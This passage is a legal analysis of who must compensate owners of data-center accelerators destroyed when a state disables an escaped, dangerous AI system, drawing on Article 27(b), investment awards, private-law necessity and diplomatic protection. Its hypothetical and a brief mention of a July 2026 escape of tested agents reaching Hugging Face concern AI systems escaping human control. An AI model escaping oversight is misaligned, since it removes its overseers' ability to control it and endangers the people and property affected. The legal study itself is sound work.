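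- **Necessity under customary law.** This is the plea in Article 25 of the ILC Articles, and it matters only after a tribunal has found a breach. Article 27 applies to this plea.

The *CMS* tribunal did not separate the two defenses. It rejected both in 2005 but still discussed what would have followed if the plea had succeeded. According to the extracts in the United Nations volume, it gave four reasons for compensation. First, Argentina's position would have made investors bear the whole cost of protecting Argentina's interests, which the tribunal thought contrary to international law and to most domestic legal systems. Second, Argentina's own expert had accepted that an investor might have a claim once the crisis was over. Third, the Commission, in its commentary, expected the parties to agree on compensation. Fourth, if they did not agree, the tribunal had to set the amount.

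This reasoning is weakest where it relies on the expert. The expert had described a claim for "compliance with its obligations once the crisis was over", which concerns Argentina's conduct after the emergency and does not obviously extend to investors' losses during it. The tribunal took its parallel on seeking agreement first from *Gaz de Bordeaux*, a French case from 1916. A gas company had to keep supplying Bordeaux despite the wartime price of coal, and the city had to share the extra cost. But the city kept receiving gas, whereas State A gets no service from the operator it shuts down.

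A three-member committee that included Crawford reviewed the *CMS* award in 2007 and sharply criticized this part of it. The committee said that the tribunal's remarks on Article 27 were unnecessary, because the plea had already failed, and that the Article leaves the question of compensation open without imposing a duty to pay. If the treaty's emergency clause had applied, Argentina would have owed nothing for the period it covered. The award of about $133 million still survived almost intact, because an annulment committee cannot correct ordinary errors of law.

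In *LG&E* (2006), on very similar facts, the tribunal accepted Argentina's defense for a period of almost 17 months. The investors argued that Article 27 still entitled them to compensation for that period. The tribunal replied that the Article does not specify whether compensation is payable, and it interpreted the treaty's emergency clause to mean that losses during the emergency "should be borne by the investor". In 2007 it awarded the investors about $57 million for losses outside that period.

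In *Sempra* (2007), Argentina argued that compensation is limited to loss after an emergency. The tribunal disagreed, writing that Article 27 "does not exclude the possibility of an eventual compensation for past events". It thought that agreements Argentina had reached with gas companies that year appeared to support this view. This is the most direct statement on timing by any of these tribunals, and it is right for the reasons given above. It carries limited weight as precedent because the tribunal had rejected the necessity plea and a later committee annulled the award.

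*Continental Casualty v. Argentina* (2008) shows how much compensation can depend on a treaty's emergency clause. The claimant was an American insurer whose Argentine investments had lost value. The tribunal found that the clause covered most of Argentina's crisis measures, so Argentina owed nothing for them. It awarded the insurer only $2.8 million, for government securities that Argentina had restructured in late 2004, after the worst of the crisis.

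The treaty protecting French investors had no such clause, so the tribunal in *EDF v. Argentina* (2012) considered necessity only under customary law, and rejected it. Among Argentina's failures, the tribunal listed that it had neither restored the earlier situation when it could nor compensated the investors. That comes close to making payment a condition of the necessity plea, but the point did not decide the case because Argentina had also failed to prove elements of Article 25.

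An older dispute suggests that an excuse might reduce the amount owed. In 1999 Congolese forces closed the Kinshasa office of Patrick Mitchell, an American lawyer, and seized documents. A committee annulled the award in Mitchell's favor in 2006 because it did not consider the law firm an investment. It remarked that even if a state of war had excused the seizure, compensation might still have been required, though the war might have affected the calculation. It cited Article 27 as evidence of a principle of international law. State A could use this remark to argue for a lower figure, and the owners could use it to argue for some payment, but it is not a precedent because it was hypothetical.

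*Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation* (2026) sorts the Argentine awards into two groups. Most tribunals rejected Argentina's necessity defense and ordered full compensation, as the tribunal in *El Paso v. Argentina* did in 2011. A minority accepted the defense but left open whether some compensation was still due. Oyarzábal puts *LG&E* in the minority, but that tribunal did decide the question and left the investor to bear the loss.

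None of these tribunals accepted necessity under customary law and then decided under Article 27 alone who should bear the loss. The tribunals that ordered payment had rejected the necessity plea, and those that ruled against payment relied on a treaty clause. State A could rely on *LG&E* and *Continental Casualty* only if a treaty with a similar clause governed the claim. The foreign investors in Argentina had also chosen to do business in the country that harmed them and could weigh the risk beforehand. An operator in State B made no such choice about State A, which strengthens the argument for compensating it.

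### Whether a rescuer should bear the cost

Private law has dealt with the same problem between neighbors, and some of its answers favor the owner. The best-known American case is *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, which the Supreme Court of Minnesota decided in 1910. A steamship was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a violent storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through. The wind repeatedly threw the ship against the dock, causing $500 of damage to the dock.

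The court thought the crew had acted prudently and done nothing wrong, but the shipowner still had to pay for the damage to the dock. The crew had deliberately saved the ship at the expense of the dock, and the court compared them to a starving person who may take food but should pay for it when able. The owner would have owed nothing if the storm had simply driven the ship into the dock.

Section 904 of the German Civil Code sets a general rule for such cases. An owner must tolerate interference with their property if it is necessary to avert a present danger and the threatened harm is far greater than the harm to the owner. The owner may then demand compensation.

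Section 228 applies when the property is the source of the danger. A person may then damage it in proportion to the danger, and has to pay only if they were at fault in causing that danger. In the example case, the 3,000 destroyed accelerators that had not been running the system would fall under section 904, and their owner could claim compensation. The other 5,000, bought for $200 million, would probably fall under section 228, and State A would owe nothing for them unless it was to blame for the emergency. The line is harder to draw for computers than for a dangerous dog, because the danger came from the software running on the chips rather than from the chips themselves.

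A claimant against a foreign government would have to show that the duty to pay is a general principle of law, rather than simply cite Minnesota or German law. General principles are a source of international law alongside treaties and custom, and the International Law Commission completed twelve draft conclusions on them in 2026 (*Seventy-seventh Session (2026)*). Under the two-stage test described in *Intervención de Chile* (Troncoso Repetto, 2025), the principle must first exist across the principal legal systems of the world and must then be suitable for use between states. The *CMS* tribunal referred to "most domestic legal systems" but gave no survey of them in that passage, and Minnesota and German law alone are not enough to meet the first stage.

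Domestic law also has cases that favor State A. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), the Supreme Court of California denied compensation to a man whose house the chief magistrate of San Francisco had blown up to stop a fire from spreading. Under the American doctrine of public necessity, a person who damages property to protect the public can escape liability, while one who does so to protect private property has to pay for the damage. A government stopping a dangerous AI system looks more like the magistrate than the shipowner.

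The comparison is weaker across a border. The owner of the San Francisco house belonged to the community that its destruction was meant to save, and that community could have voted to compensate the owner. The operator from State C is not a member of State A's community. To the operator, State A resembles the shipowner, who saved his own property by damaging somebody else's.

In a 2022 article in the *Harvard International Law Journal*, Gabriella Blum and John Goldberg used private law, comparing states with private parties, to examine the claim that a state may use force against an armed group in another state that is unable or unwilling to stop the group. That situation is close to a takedown, since in both cases the danger may come from someone other than the host government. Their analogy may even suit a takedown better, because necessity in international law does not depend on any fault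 by the host.

State A would first reply that the takedown benefited State B too. If the AI system was about to attack State B's hospitals or wreck the rest of the data center, the takedown partly served the claimants' own interests. If the 3,000 accelerators would have been lost anyway, the takedown may have caused their owner no additional loss. State A would need evidence for these claims, and it could not assume that a system threatening State A also threatened State B.

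Under the maritime rule of general average, if a captain throws some cargo overboard to save the voyage, the ship's owner and everyone whose cargo survives help cover the loss in proportion to the value each had saved. By that logic, a benefit to State B would reduce State A's payment but not cancel it.

The other reply is that a duty to pay may deter a state from acting when it should. Suppose, with invented figures, that the takedown prevents $1 billion of harm spread equally over ten states, including State A. State A saves $100 million. If it has to pay $320 million for destroyed accelerators, it loses $220 million by acting, although the ten states together gain $680 million. This argument is sound, but it is a reason to divide the cost among the states that the takedown protected, not to leave it with the owners of the accelerators.

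A duty to pay also encourages states to take more care. If State A owes nothing for bystanders' machines, it has little financial reason to take an extra hour to look for a way to spare them. For the 3,000 accelerators in particular, the private-law argument for payment is therefore strong, and the counterarguments bear more on how much is owed and who pays than on whether payment is owed at all. But until a claimant can show that states or their legal systems generally accept this argument, it remains an argument about what the law should be.

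### The Commission's new project on compensation

The Commission may now return to the question it left open. In 2025 it added compensation for wrongful acts to its work program and put Mārtiņš Paparinskis in charge. That October, Chile repeated at the United Nations a request that the project cover Article 27(b). Chile wants the Commission to specify when a state with a valid excuse still owes compensation, and whether that compensation differs from what wrongdoers owe under Article 36.

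At least three members backed the idea in July 2026. Oyarzábal, an Argentine member, welcomed Chile's proposal on July 10 and referred to statements by his colleagues Galindo and Reinisch the day before. Oyarzábal argued that the 2001 solution assumed two governments would negotiate with each other. In investment arbitration, a private company brings the claim and a tribunal imposes the result, so the lack of a rule has produced contradictory awards.

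The project's original plan makes compensation for an excused takedown harder to include. In 2024, Paparinskis proposed taking as given the distinction between compensation for wrongful acts and liability for acts that international law does not prohibit. An excused takedown could fall on either side of that distinction, because the ILC Articles never settled whether necessity makes an act lawful. If the project keeps strictly to wrongful acts, the question could be left out of two of the Commission's projects for a second time.

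Paparinskis and Oyarzábal also disagree about how general the new rules should be. Paparinskis started from the assumption that the consequences of a breach are the same for every kind of obligation, unless a special rule applies. Oyarzábal wants compensation tailored to the obligation, and warns against relying too heavily on investment awards, which differ widely. His warning matters for Article 27(b) because nearly all modern rulings on it are investment awards.

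Oyarzábal also takes the deterrence argument seriously, supporting a safeguard against "crippling compensation" and suggesting an examination of whether a state's legitimate public purpose should affect the amount it owes. These remarks were mainly about awards to investors, but State A could make the same arguments after a takedown that protected people well beyond its borders.

The International Law Commission debated Paparinskis's first report in 2026 and asked the United Nations Secretariat for a background study, due for the session after next. The Commission's summary of the session mentions no decision on Article 27(b). Governments could next comment that autumn in the General Assembly's Sixth (Legal) Committee, which began debating the Commission's work on October 26, according to the committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026). Even if the Commission takes up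 Chile's proposal, its answer will not bind states by itself. Oyarzábal would prefer the project to produce principles, guidelines or conclusions, which governments and tribunals could follow or ignore.

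## Deciding who must pay

Article 27(b) does not specify who must pay. The only possible payer mentioned in the United Nations commentary is the state that invokes the plea, which is State A in the example. State A chose to carry out the takedown, and the owners can usually identify it long before anyone knows who released the dangerous system. But any partners of State A, State B if it ignored warnings, and whoever built the system might also owe a share, either directly to the owners or by reimbursing State A.

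### Companies, partners and suppliers

State A could order a chip maker to send a command that disables the chips, rather than touch the servers itself. Under Article 8, a company's conduct counts as the state's if the company acts on the state's instructions, under its direction, or under its control. The order to the chip maker would therefore make the shutdown State A's own act.

Control is much harder to prove without an order. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that the United States had financed and supported the contra rebels but was not responsible for everything they did. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had effective control of the particular operations. By that test, a government that only funds a security firm is not responsible for a takedown that the firm carries out on its own initiative, unless the government later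 adopts the act. According to the commentary, owning the firm is not enough either, unless the state uses its ownership to bring about the particular result.

A contractor may also do more than State A asked. Suppose State A hires a firm to disable the 5,000 accelerators running the dangerous system, and the firm also wipes the storage attached to them. The commentary's test is whether the firm's extra actions were incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Wiping attached storage looks incidental, so State A would pay for that damage. If the firm broke into an unrelated company's network, the firm itself would probably be responsible, unless State A had effective control of the operation.

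If several states carry out a wrongful takedown together, Article 47 lets an injured state hold each of them responsible. The injured state cannot collect more than it lost, and a state that pays may have a claim against the others. For example, Nauru, a Pacific island damaged by phosphate mining, sued only Australia, which had administered the island on behalf of itself, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The International Court of Justice let the case go ahead but left open whether Australia would owe all of the damages or only part. Australia then settled for the full amount of the claim, payable in installments, and the other two governments later agreed to contribute.

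A state that only supplies intelligence or access is responsible under Article 16 if it knows the circumstances that make the other state's act wrongful, intends to facilitate that act, and would have broken the law by doing the same thing itself. It pays only for the injury its own help caused. If State E gave State A the only working credentials for the data center, a tribunal could attribute the whole loss to both states. If State E merely confirmed a location State A already knew, it would owe little or nothing.

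But Article 16 applies only if the state receiving the help commits a wrongful act. If necessity excuses State A's takedown, State E owes nothing under Article 16 for the excused period, however much it gained. After American aircraft flew from British bases to bomb Libya in 1986, Britain similarly denied responsibility by arguing that the raid was lawful self-defense.

State E loses this protection on day 13, when the late period begins. If it knowingly keeps supplying access so that State A can maintain the block, it is assisting an ordinary breach. If State E got the credentials by breaking into networks in State B, it needs its own excuse for that intrusion.

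### When an international organization gives the order

The United Nations Security Council can legally require states to act. If it ordered the takedown, State A could rely on the United Nations Charter and might not need to plead necessity. The ILC Articles do not change the Charter's effects, so the Council's resolution would be the natural place to settle who pays.

The Commission adopted a separate set of articles for other organizations in 2011. Under these articles, an organization is responsible if it evades one of its obligations by binding its members to do what it may not do itself. As with a state, a plea of necessity leaves open whether the organization must compensate for material loss. Members are not liable merely because they belong to the organization. They must help it fund compensation only to the extent its rules require, and those rules may require little.

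State A would still be responsible for carrying out the order. In 1999 Turkey told a World Trade Organization panel that its textile restrictions had been imposed by its customs union with the European Communities. The panel attributed the restrictions to Turkey because the Turkish government had adopted them, or had at least implemented, applied and monitored them.

### Whether rules for wrongdoers fit an excused takedown

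Article 47 and Article 39, which takes account of a victim's own negligence, both concern wrongful acts. So they apply directly to the late period but only by analogy to the excused period, and the analogy fits some parts of these rules better than others.

The ban on collecting twice for the same loss is easy to apply even when the state that destroyed the property had an excuse. A company that loses $10 million of equipment has a material loss of $10 million either way.

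Article 39, which reduces compensation when the victim was careless, also suits cases where the state that caused the harm has a valid excuse. It would be odd to make that state pay more than a wrongdoer would. The Commission borrowed the article's wording from the 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects, which already applied the idea to states that owe compensation without having broken any law. However, the convention requires gross negligence by the victim, while Article 39 requires only negligence.

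Making each member of a coalition liable for the whole loss is harder to justify after an excused takedown than after a wrongful one, in which every participant has committed the wrong. Participants in an excused takedown owe payment because they protected themselves at somebody else's expense, which suggests charging each of them for the protection it received. The space convention makes two states jointly liable if their spacecraft collide and damage a third state's property. The victim can collect the full amount from either state, and the two then divide the bill according to fault, or equally if they cannot establish fault. But states accepted that rule in a treaty, and the United Nations commentary treats it as a special regime.

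Without such a treaty, the owners might have to ask each coalition member for its share and lose the share of any member that refused. The Nauru settlement is a better model, because one government paid the whole claim and the others contributed afterwards.

The Commission could strengthen the analogy. Oyarzábal lists concurrent causes and contribution to the injury among the limits on compensation that should apply "whatever the regime". He was discussing wrongful acts, but he also wants the Commission's new project to cover Article 27(b).

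### A host state that knew of the danger

State A has a good argument for paying less if State B knew about the dangerous system and let it run. The relevant standard is due diligence, the care a state must take to stop others from using its territory to harm other states. Arbitrators applied this standard in 1872 when they ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for failing to stop the *Alabama* and other Confederate warships from leaving British ports.

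The modern formula for due diligence comes from the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, which arose when British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), derives two conditions from the judgment. First, the state must know of the potential harm, and the presence of the danger on its territory does not by itself prove that it knew. Second, there must be a real possibility that reasonable action by the state would prevent or reduce the harm.

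A United Nations expert group concluded in 2021 that a state has the necessary knowledge of a cyber operation if it is aware of the activity or "has been notified in good faith". The group did not expect states to monitor all computer activity in their territory.

These tests separate a negligent State B from an innocent one. If State A sent State B the addresses of the affected machines a week before the takedown, and State B could have ordered the operator to isolate them but did nothing, it would be fair to reduce the payment. If the system had copied itself into the data center overnight and nobody had told State B, then State B would not have been negligent and the payment should not be reduced on that ground.

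The difficult cases lie in between, such as when State B's regulator received an operator's report but did not read it. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* (July 2026), Oyarzábal urged the Commission to examine more closely when a state "ought to have known" of a risk. He thought that better technology raises the standard, but that a tribunal should also consider what each state can do. By that reasoning, State B was not negligent if it had no specialists, asked for help and received none.

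The 2021 wording is a poor fit for an AI system that has escaped human control. The expert group had in mind states and other actors who use computers to commit wrongful acts, and nobody is using the escaped system. *Corfu Channel* is a closer match, because Albania was responsible for failing to warn ships about mines it apparently had not laid. Similarly, State B could at least warn other states about a system it did not release.

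*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction, even though the probability is uncertain. It bases this duty on the precautionary principle and the right to life. If this is right, State B could be at fault for having no safety rules for its data centers, even if nobody had warned it. But the duty would also bind State A, which could itself be at fault if the system came from one of its own companies and it had failed to regulate that company. The duty is also too contested for State A to rely on it to reduce what it must pay.

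Lawyers also disagree about whether due diligence is binding in cyberspace. *Due diligence*, by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research center in Estonia, lists Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada among the states that have called it a voluntary norm. *Due Diligence in International Law* (Ridings, 2025) finds that states have treated it both as a duty in its own right and as a standard for judging whether a state has met some other duty. Ridings leads the Commission's project on the subject, which produced its first report in 2026 and has not settled the point.

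The disagreement matters less for reducing State B's claim than for making State B reimburse State A. Article 39 requires negligence but not a breach of international law, so State B's inaction could reduce its claim even if due diligence is only voluntary. State A can claim reimbursement, however, only if State B broke a binding duty.

State B would have a decent argument against even a reduction in compensation. The United Nations commentary describes negligence under Article 39 as a lack of care for one's *own* property or rights, but State B was careless about the safety of others. State A could answer that the same inaction also endangered data centers in State B.

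A reduction for State B's negligence should affect only claims that State B brings. Article 39 covers negligence by the claimant state and by the people or companies on whose behalf it claims. The operator in the example case comes from State C, and neither the operator nor State C controls State B's regulator. In *Corfu Channel*, Yugoslavia had apparently laid the mines, yet nobody suggested that this reduced what Albania owed Britain. By analogy, State A should pay State C in full and then seek State B's share from State B.

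If the operator was careless, for example by ignoring its alarms, State A can ask for a reduction in compensation even when State C brings the claim. In the *Delagoa Bay Railway* arbitration, the arbitrators reduced what Portugal owed because of the concession company's conduct.

The rule is hardest on a careful company from State B, because if State B brings the claim, State B's negligence may reduce the payment. The company would then have to ask State B for the rest.

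### Sending the bill to the developer

It seems fairer to charge whoever built or released the dangerous system than to charge the state that stopped it. The best model is the *Principles on the allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006), which the International Law Commission drafted and the UN General Assembly commended to governments. They cover accidents that can happen even when the state concerned has met its duty to prevent them.

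Under the principles, each state should make the person in command or control of a hazardous activity, called the "operator", liable for the damage without proof of fault. States should require the operator to carry insurance or other financial security. If the money runs short, the state where the activity took place should ensure that more is available. In a takedown, the operator would usually be the developer or user of the AI system, not the company running the data center.

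This model would suit the owners of the destroyed accelerators because they would not have to prove that the developer was careless. The principles also count the cost of reasonable response measures as damage, so a claimant could argue that the loss of bystanders' equipment in a takedown is part of that cost.

Nobody controls an escaped system when the takedown happens, so it makes more sense to look for whoever controlled it last. In the July 2026 escape that reached Hugging Face, that was OpenAI, which was testing the agents. If a criminal downloads a model and removes its safeguards, the last person in control is the criminal, who may be impossible to find or unable to pay.

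A developer would also object that State A, not the AI system, destroyed the equipment. Oyarzábal notes that the International Court of Justice requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between a wrongful act and the injury. If a tribunal applied a similar test here, it should find that link for the machines State A had to destroy, because a developer can foresee that a government will shut down computers running a dangerous system. The tribunal should exclude losses from the 28 days of delay, which State A caused.

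The principles are only recommendations, so the claimant needs a national law that makes the developer liable. They also may not fit purely digital harm. The Commission's companion articles of 2001, on preventing such accidents, cover only activities that may cause harm through their "physical consequences". A system that damaged a power grid would fit that description better than one that only deleted files.

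It is better for State A to compensate the owners and then recover the money from the developer than to refuse to pay because the owners could claim from the developer instead. If the owners had to go to the developer first, they would have to wait for the investigation and risk finding the developer bankrupt. And if the developer was one of State A's own companies, State B could argue that State A's lax regulation had contributed to the emergency, which might defeat the plea.

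### Sharing the loss among those who were saved

General average, the maritime rule for sharing the loss of sacrificed cargo, could be used to divide the cost of a takedown. Under the York-Antwerp Rules, which shipping contracts commonly adopt, a sacrifice must be extraordinary, intentional, reasonable and made for the common safety. Destroying bystanders' AI accelerators to stop a system that threatens several states could meet all four conditions.

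The sacrificed cargo counts in the calculation too, so its owner bears a small share of the loss and does no better than the owners whose cargo survived. If one party's fault caused the danger, the others still contribute, but they can then seek compensation from the party at fault.

One weakness in the comparison is that cargo owners usually agree to general average in their shipping contracts, whereas the states that a takedown protects have made no such agreement. No general rule of international law makes a state pay for a rescue it did not request. General average is therefore a way to calculate shares among states willing to pay, but it gives State A no right to collect them.

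A worked example shows how much the choice of rule matters. The figures are invented and separate from those in the example case:

- The takedown destroys equipment worth $100 million, owned by careful companies from State B. Compensation is due for all of it, and the developer cannot pay.
- State B ignored a clear warning, and a tribunal attributes 30% of the loss to its inaction.
- State A acts with three partners, States E, F and G.
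- The takedown protects property worth $1 billion in State A, $400 million in E, $80 million in F, $20 million in G, $300 million in State B and $100 million in other states.

The total value, including the destroyed equipment, is $2 billion, so under general average each party contributes 5% of its value. Each row below applies a single rule.

| Rule | State A | E, F and G together | State B | Other protected states | Equipment owners |
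|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting state alone | $100 million | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Reduction for host-state fault | $70 million | $0 | $30 million | $0 | $0 |
| Equal shares in the coalition | $25 million | $75 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Shares by value saved | $50 million | $25 million | $15 million | $5 million | $5 million |

The $30 million in the second row is based on the assumption that State B compensates its own companies. If State B refuses, the companies bear that part of the loss.

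If State A alone must pay, it has the strongest reason to avoid destroying bystanders' machines, because it pays for each one it destroys. But its partners are protected without paying, and State B has no financial reason to deal with the danger early.

Reducing compensation for host-state fault gives State B a reason to act on warnings and State A a reason to send them, since an unaware host can become negligent if it ignores a warning. A tribunal should count only warnings that identify the machines and leave time to act, so that states don't send vague ones just to reduce what they might later owe.

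Equal shares are the easiest to calculate, but they discourage small states from joining. State G would pay $25 million to protect property worth $20 million. If State A chooses the targets, equal shares also give it less reason to be careful, because it pays only 25 cents for each extra dollar of damage.

If states pay in proportion to the value the shutdown saved each of them, G pays $1 million, and states that benefited without helping also contribute. However, somebody has to estimate what the AI system would have destroyed, and every state that might have to pay has a reason to play down the danger. State A has the least room to do so, because its plea depends on a grave peril to one of its own essential interests. The method also has no obvious way to value lives saved.

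The rules work better together. State A could pay the owners the full $100 million at once, recover $30 million from State B for its negligence, and divide the other $70 million within the coalition in proportion to value saved. State A would then bear about $46.7 million, E $18.7 million, F $3.7 million and G $0.9 million. The owners would not have to wait for the governments to agree on their shares, but State A would carry the risk that the others never pay. It could recover from State B only by proving that B had breached a binding duty, and from its partners probably only if they had agreed to share the cost.

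## Deciding who may claim and by what route

State A has to know whom to pay, no matter how governments share the cost. The United Nations commentary on Article 27(b) refers to material loss suffered by "any State directly affected", so it treats governments as the claimants. But most of the loss in the example case fell on companies and their customers. They can get compensation from State A only through their own governments, a court, or a settlement that gives them a share.

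The example case does not specify who owned the building and the chips. Suppose a company from State B owned the building, and the chips belonged to a company that was formed to finance them and bought them with money from a bank.

| Who lost | What they lost | Own claim against State A under international law | Usual route to payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| State B | Respect for its territory; any government servers | Yes | Direct negotiation |
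| Building owner | Damage to the building; rent | No | State of nationality |
| Chip owner | Destroyed accelerators | No | State of nationality |
| Bank | Security for its loan | No | Contract claim against the chip owner; perhaps its own state |
| Operator | Income; cost of repairs and checks | No | State of nationality |
| Cloud customers | Service; data | No | State of nationality; a small contract claim against the operator |
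| Customers' own users | Access to a service | No | Contract claim against the customer |
| Third state with government data on the machines | Its data | Yes, if State A broke a duty owed to it | Direct negotiation |

Contracts shift some of these losses before any government gets involved, though none of them binds State A. Equipment leases often require the operator to keep paying rent even after the machines are destroyed, which moves the loss from the chip owner to the operator. Cloud contracts commonly excuse the operator for events beyond its control and limit refunds to credits, so customers can recover little.

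### Which states are "directly affected"

State B clearly qualifies because the servers stood on its territory. States C and D have to explain why a private company's loss counts as their own. The traditional answer comes from the Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel, who wrote in 1758 that whoever mistreats a citizen indirectly injures the citizen's state. The International Law Commission has called this idea a fiction and an exaggeration, but without it Article 27(b) would cover little except government property. The 1905 Orinoco award also supports including private losses because it required compensation for a French company.

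States C and D must also identify a duty that State A owed to them. The rule on territorial sovereignty protects State B. Customary law also protects foreigners' property, but that protection developed for foreigners who had gone to live or trade in the state that harmed them, and the operator never brought these servers to State A. The commentary's concern for "an innocent third State" gives State C a respectable argument for joining the negotiations. That argument would be weaker in court, because the commentary does not specify what State A must have done to the third state.

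The word "directly" probably excludes more remote losses. If a retailer in State D cannot take orders for a week, its suppliers in other countries also lose money, but those suppliers' governments could not easily claim to be directly affected.

Government data is a special case because a state claims in its own right when the property is its own. Estonia keeps copies of important government records in a data center in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement that gives the site protection similar to an embassy's. The agreement binds Luxembourg but not a third country that disables the data center. An embassy's own archives have wider protection, since the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes them inviolable "wherever they may be". A takedown that erased embassy files would therefore give the sending state a clearer claim than one that erased its tax records.

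### Which government can take up a company's claim

Diplomatic protection is the procedure by which a state takes up a claim for injury to one of its nationals. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection with commentaries* (2006) set out the conditions, starting with nationality. A company normally has the nationality of the state under whose law it was incorporated.

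Richardson and colleagues estimate that foreign companies operate about 53% of data centers outside the United States by investment value. Domestic companies operate 11%, and the remaining 36% has no identifiable operator. The foreign share appears to include Chinese companies' data centers inside China. Without those, it is about 49%, still roughly three quarters of the value with a known operator.

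These figures classify operators by headquarters, but diplomatic protection depends mainly on where a company is incorporated. Foreign operators often work through a local subsidiary. If the operator in the example case had run the data center through a subsidiary incorporated in State B, State B would be the state entitled to claim for the subsidiary's losses. State C's company would be only the parent, whose investment had lost value. Incorporating in State B could cost the operator money, because State B's own negligence may reduce what State A owes on State B's claims.

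There is an exception for companies that exist mostly on paper. Another state counts as the state of nationality if its nationals or other foreigners control the company, the company does no substantial business where it is incorporated, and both its management and its financial control are in that other state. This exception could cover the chip owner. If its founders incorporated it on a small island for tax reasons but its management and financial control are both in State C, then State C may claim. If management is in State C and financial control is in State D, the exception does not apply and only the island may claim, though it has little reason to pursue State A on behalf of a company with so few ties to it.

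The company must also keep its nationality from the date of the injury until its government formally presents the claim. Reincorporating abroad before then usually ends the claim, because the law treats the reincorporated company as a new one. If the takedown causes the company to collapse, its former state may still claim for the injury.

Universities, foundations and other organizations can receive diplomatic protection too, as long as they are not part of the state. A private university that lost research data would need its government to take up the claim under these rules. A state university's claim would normally fall under the rules for state property.

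### Why shareholders and lenders usually have to wait

When a foreign state harms a company, the shareholders' own governments normally cannot bring a claim on their behalf. The leading case concerned Barcelona Traction, a Canadian company that supplied electricity in Spain through its subsidiaries. Spanish courts declared it bankrupt in 1948, and Belgium later sued Spain on behalf of the company's Belgian shareholders. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) rejected the claim in 1970. It reasoned that the rights at stake belonged to the company, so only Canada could protect them. It also said that letting every shareholder's state sue would produce a confusing mass of claims. Canada had by then stopped pressing the case.

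Guinea sought an exception to this rule for Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a businessman who owned two companies in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Congolese government had expelled him in 1996 while his companies were trying to collect debts. Guinea argued that it could claim for the companies "by substitution", because the only state entitled to protect them was the one accused of harming them. In *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2007), the ICJ found no such exception in customary law at that time and let Guinea proceed only on Diallo's personal rights and his direct rights as a shareholder, such as a say in running the companies. In 2012 the court awarded Guinea $95,000 for the harm to Diallo, none of it for the companies' losses.

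At a later stage of the case, the *Joint dissenting opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Yusuf* objected that investment treaties now protect shareholders far better than customary law does, and called the state of customary law "unsatisfactory". The criticism is fair, but it does not help the operator in the example case.

The Commission's 2006 articles do allow shareholders' states to claim where the state that harmed a company had also required its owners to incorporate it there. That exception would not help State C either. State B might well have required a local subsidiary, as governments that want control over their data centers sometimes do, but State A caused the harm.

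The Commission found no clear authority on lenders, but it saw no good reason in principle to stop a state from protecting nationals who hold a company's debt. The bank in the example could therefore ask its government for help, though State A would object to paying both the chip owner for an accelerator and the bank for the loan that bought it.

The reasoning in *Barcelona Traction* also suggests limiting claims to those whose own rights were infringed. If the takedown erased a customer's only records, that customer has lost something of its own. A person who could not use the customer's app for a few days was inconvenienced, but it is hard to say that State A infringed any of their rights. No court has decided where this limit falls for cloud services.

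### Whether the owners must sue in State A first

A government may bring a national's claim only after the national has exhausted local remedies. The operator would have to use every available and effective remedy in State A's courts and agencies, including an appeal to the highest court if the law allows one. It need not ask officials for a favor, because that does not count as a remedy.

The requirement to exhaust local remedies applies to claims for injury to a state's nationals, not to claims for injury to the state itself. State B can therefore protest immediately about the violation of its territory. Adding its companies' losses to that protest would not exempt them from the requirement, because a tribunal looks at which kind of injury predominates. When the United States sued Italy over the losses of two American companies, it argued that part of its case concerned a breach of its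 own treaty rights. The ICJ held in 1989 that the requirement applied because the claim as a whole was mainly about the alleged damage to the companies, but it found that they had exhausted their remedies.

The owners' best argument for bypassing State A's courts is that they had no connection with State A. The Commission accepts an exception where the injured person had "no relevant connection" with the state responsible, such as when radioactive fallout from another country damages someone's property. An operator in State B whose machines State A disabled from abroad is in a similar position. Selling cloud services to State A's citizens should not defeat the exception, though State A might argue that it does. The connection has to relate to the injury, and selling services in a country does not mean accepting its courts as the place to bring claims over an attack on servers elsewhere. The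 Commission acknowledged in 2006 that neither court decisions nor state practice gave clear guidance on this exception.

The owners can also skip State A's courts if those courts offer no reasonable possibility of effective redress, which may well be the case. In August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the El-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, which US officials linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owner denied any such link and sought $50 million. American appeals courts rejected related lawsuits in 2004 and 2010 without deciding whether the officials had been right, because they considered the choice of a military target a political question. A government that had shut down a foreign data center to stop a dangerous AI system could make much the same argument.

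### A government's freedom to refuse

A company that meets all these conditions still has no right under international law to its government's help. In *Barcelona Traction*, the ICJ called the state the "sole judge" of whether to grant protection and when to end it. State C could decline to press the operator's claim for reasons unrelated to its merits, for example because State C depends on State A for its defense or supplied the intelligence for the takedown.

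Domestic law sometimes limits a government's freedom to refuse help to its nationals. Many constitutions give citizens a right to protection abroad, and South Africa's Constitutional Court has said that judges could review a refusal to help a citizen facing gross human rights abuse. A company seeking money for damaged servers has a weaker case, so a government could probably refuse it with little legal risk.

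International law also does not clearly oblige a government to hand over the money it collects. The Commission only recommends that the government pay the injured person, after reasonable deductions, and consider that person's views before settling. In practice, governments usually do pay. Edwin Parker, who decided disputes between the United States and Germany after the First World War, thought nobody could cite a case in which a government had hesitated to pass on an award made for a named national, except because of fraud or mistake. A company should ask its government to name it and its loss in the claim, because a payment for a country's losses in general leaves more room for argument.

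### A procedure designed for wrongful acts

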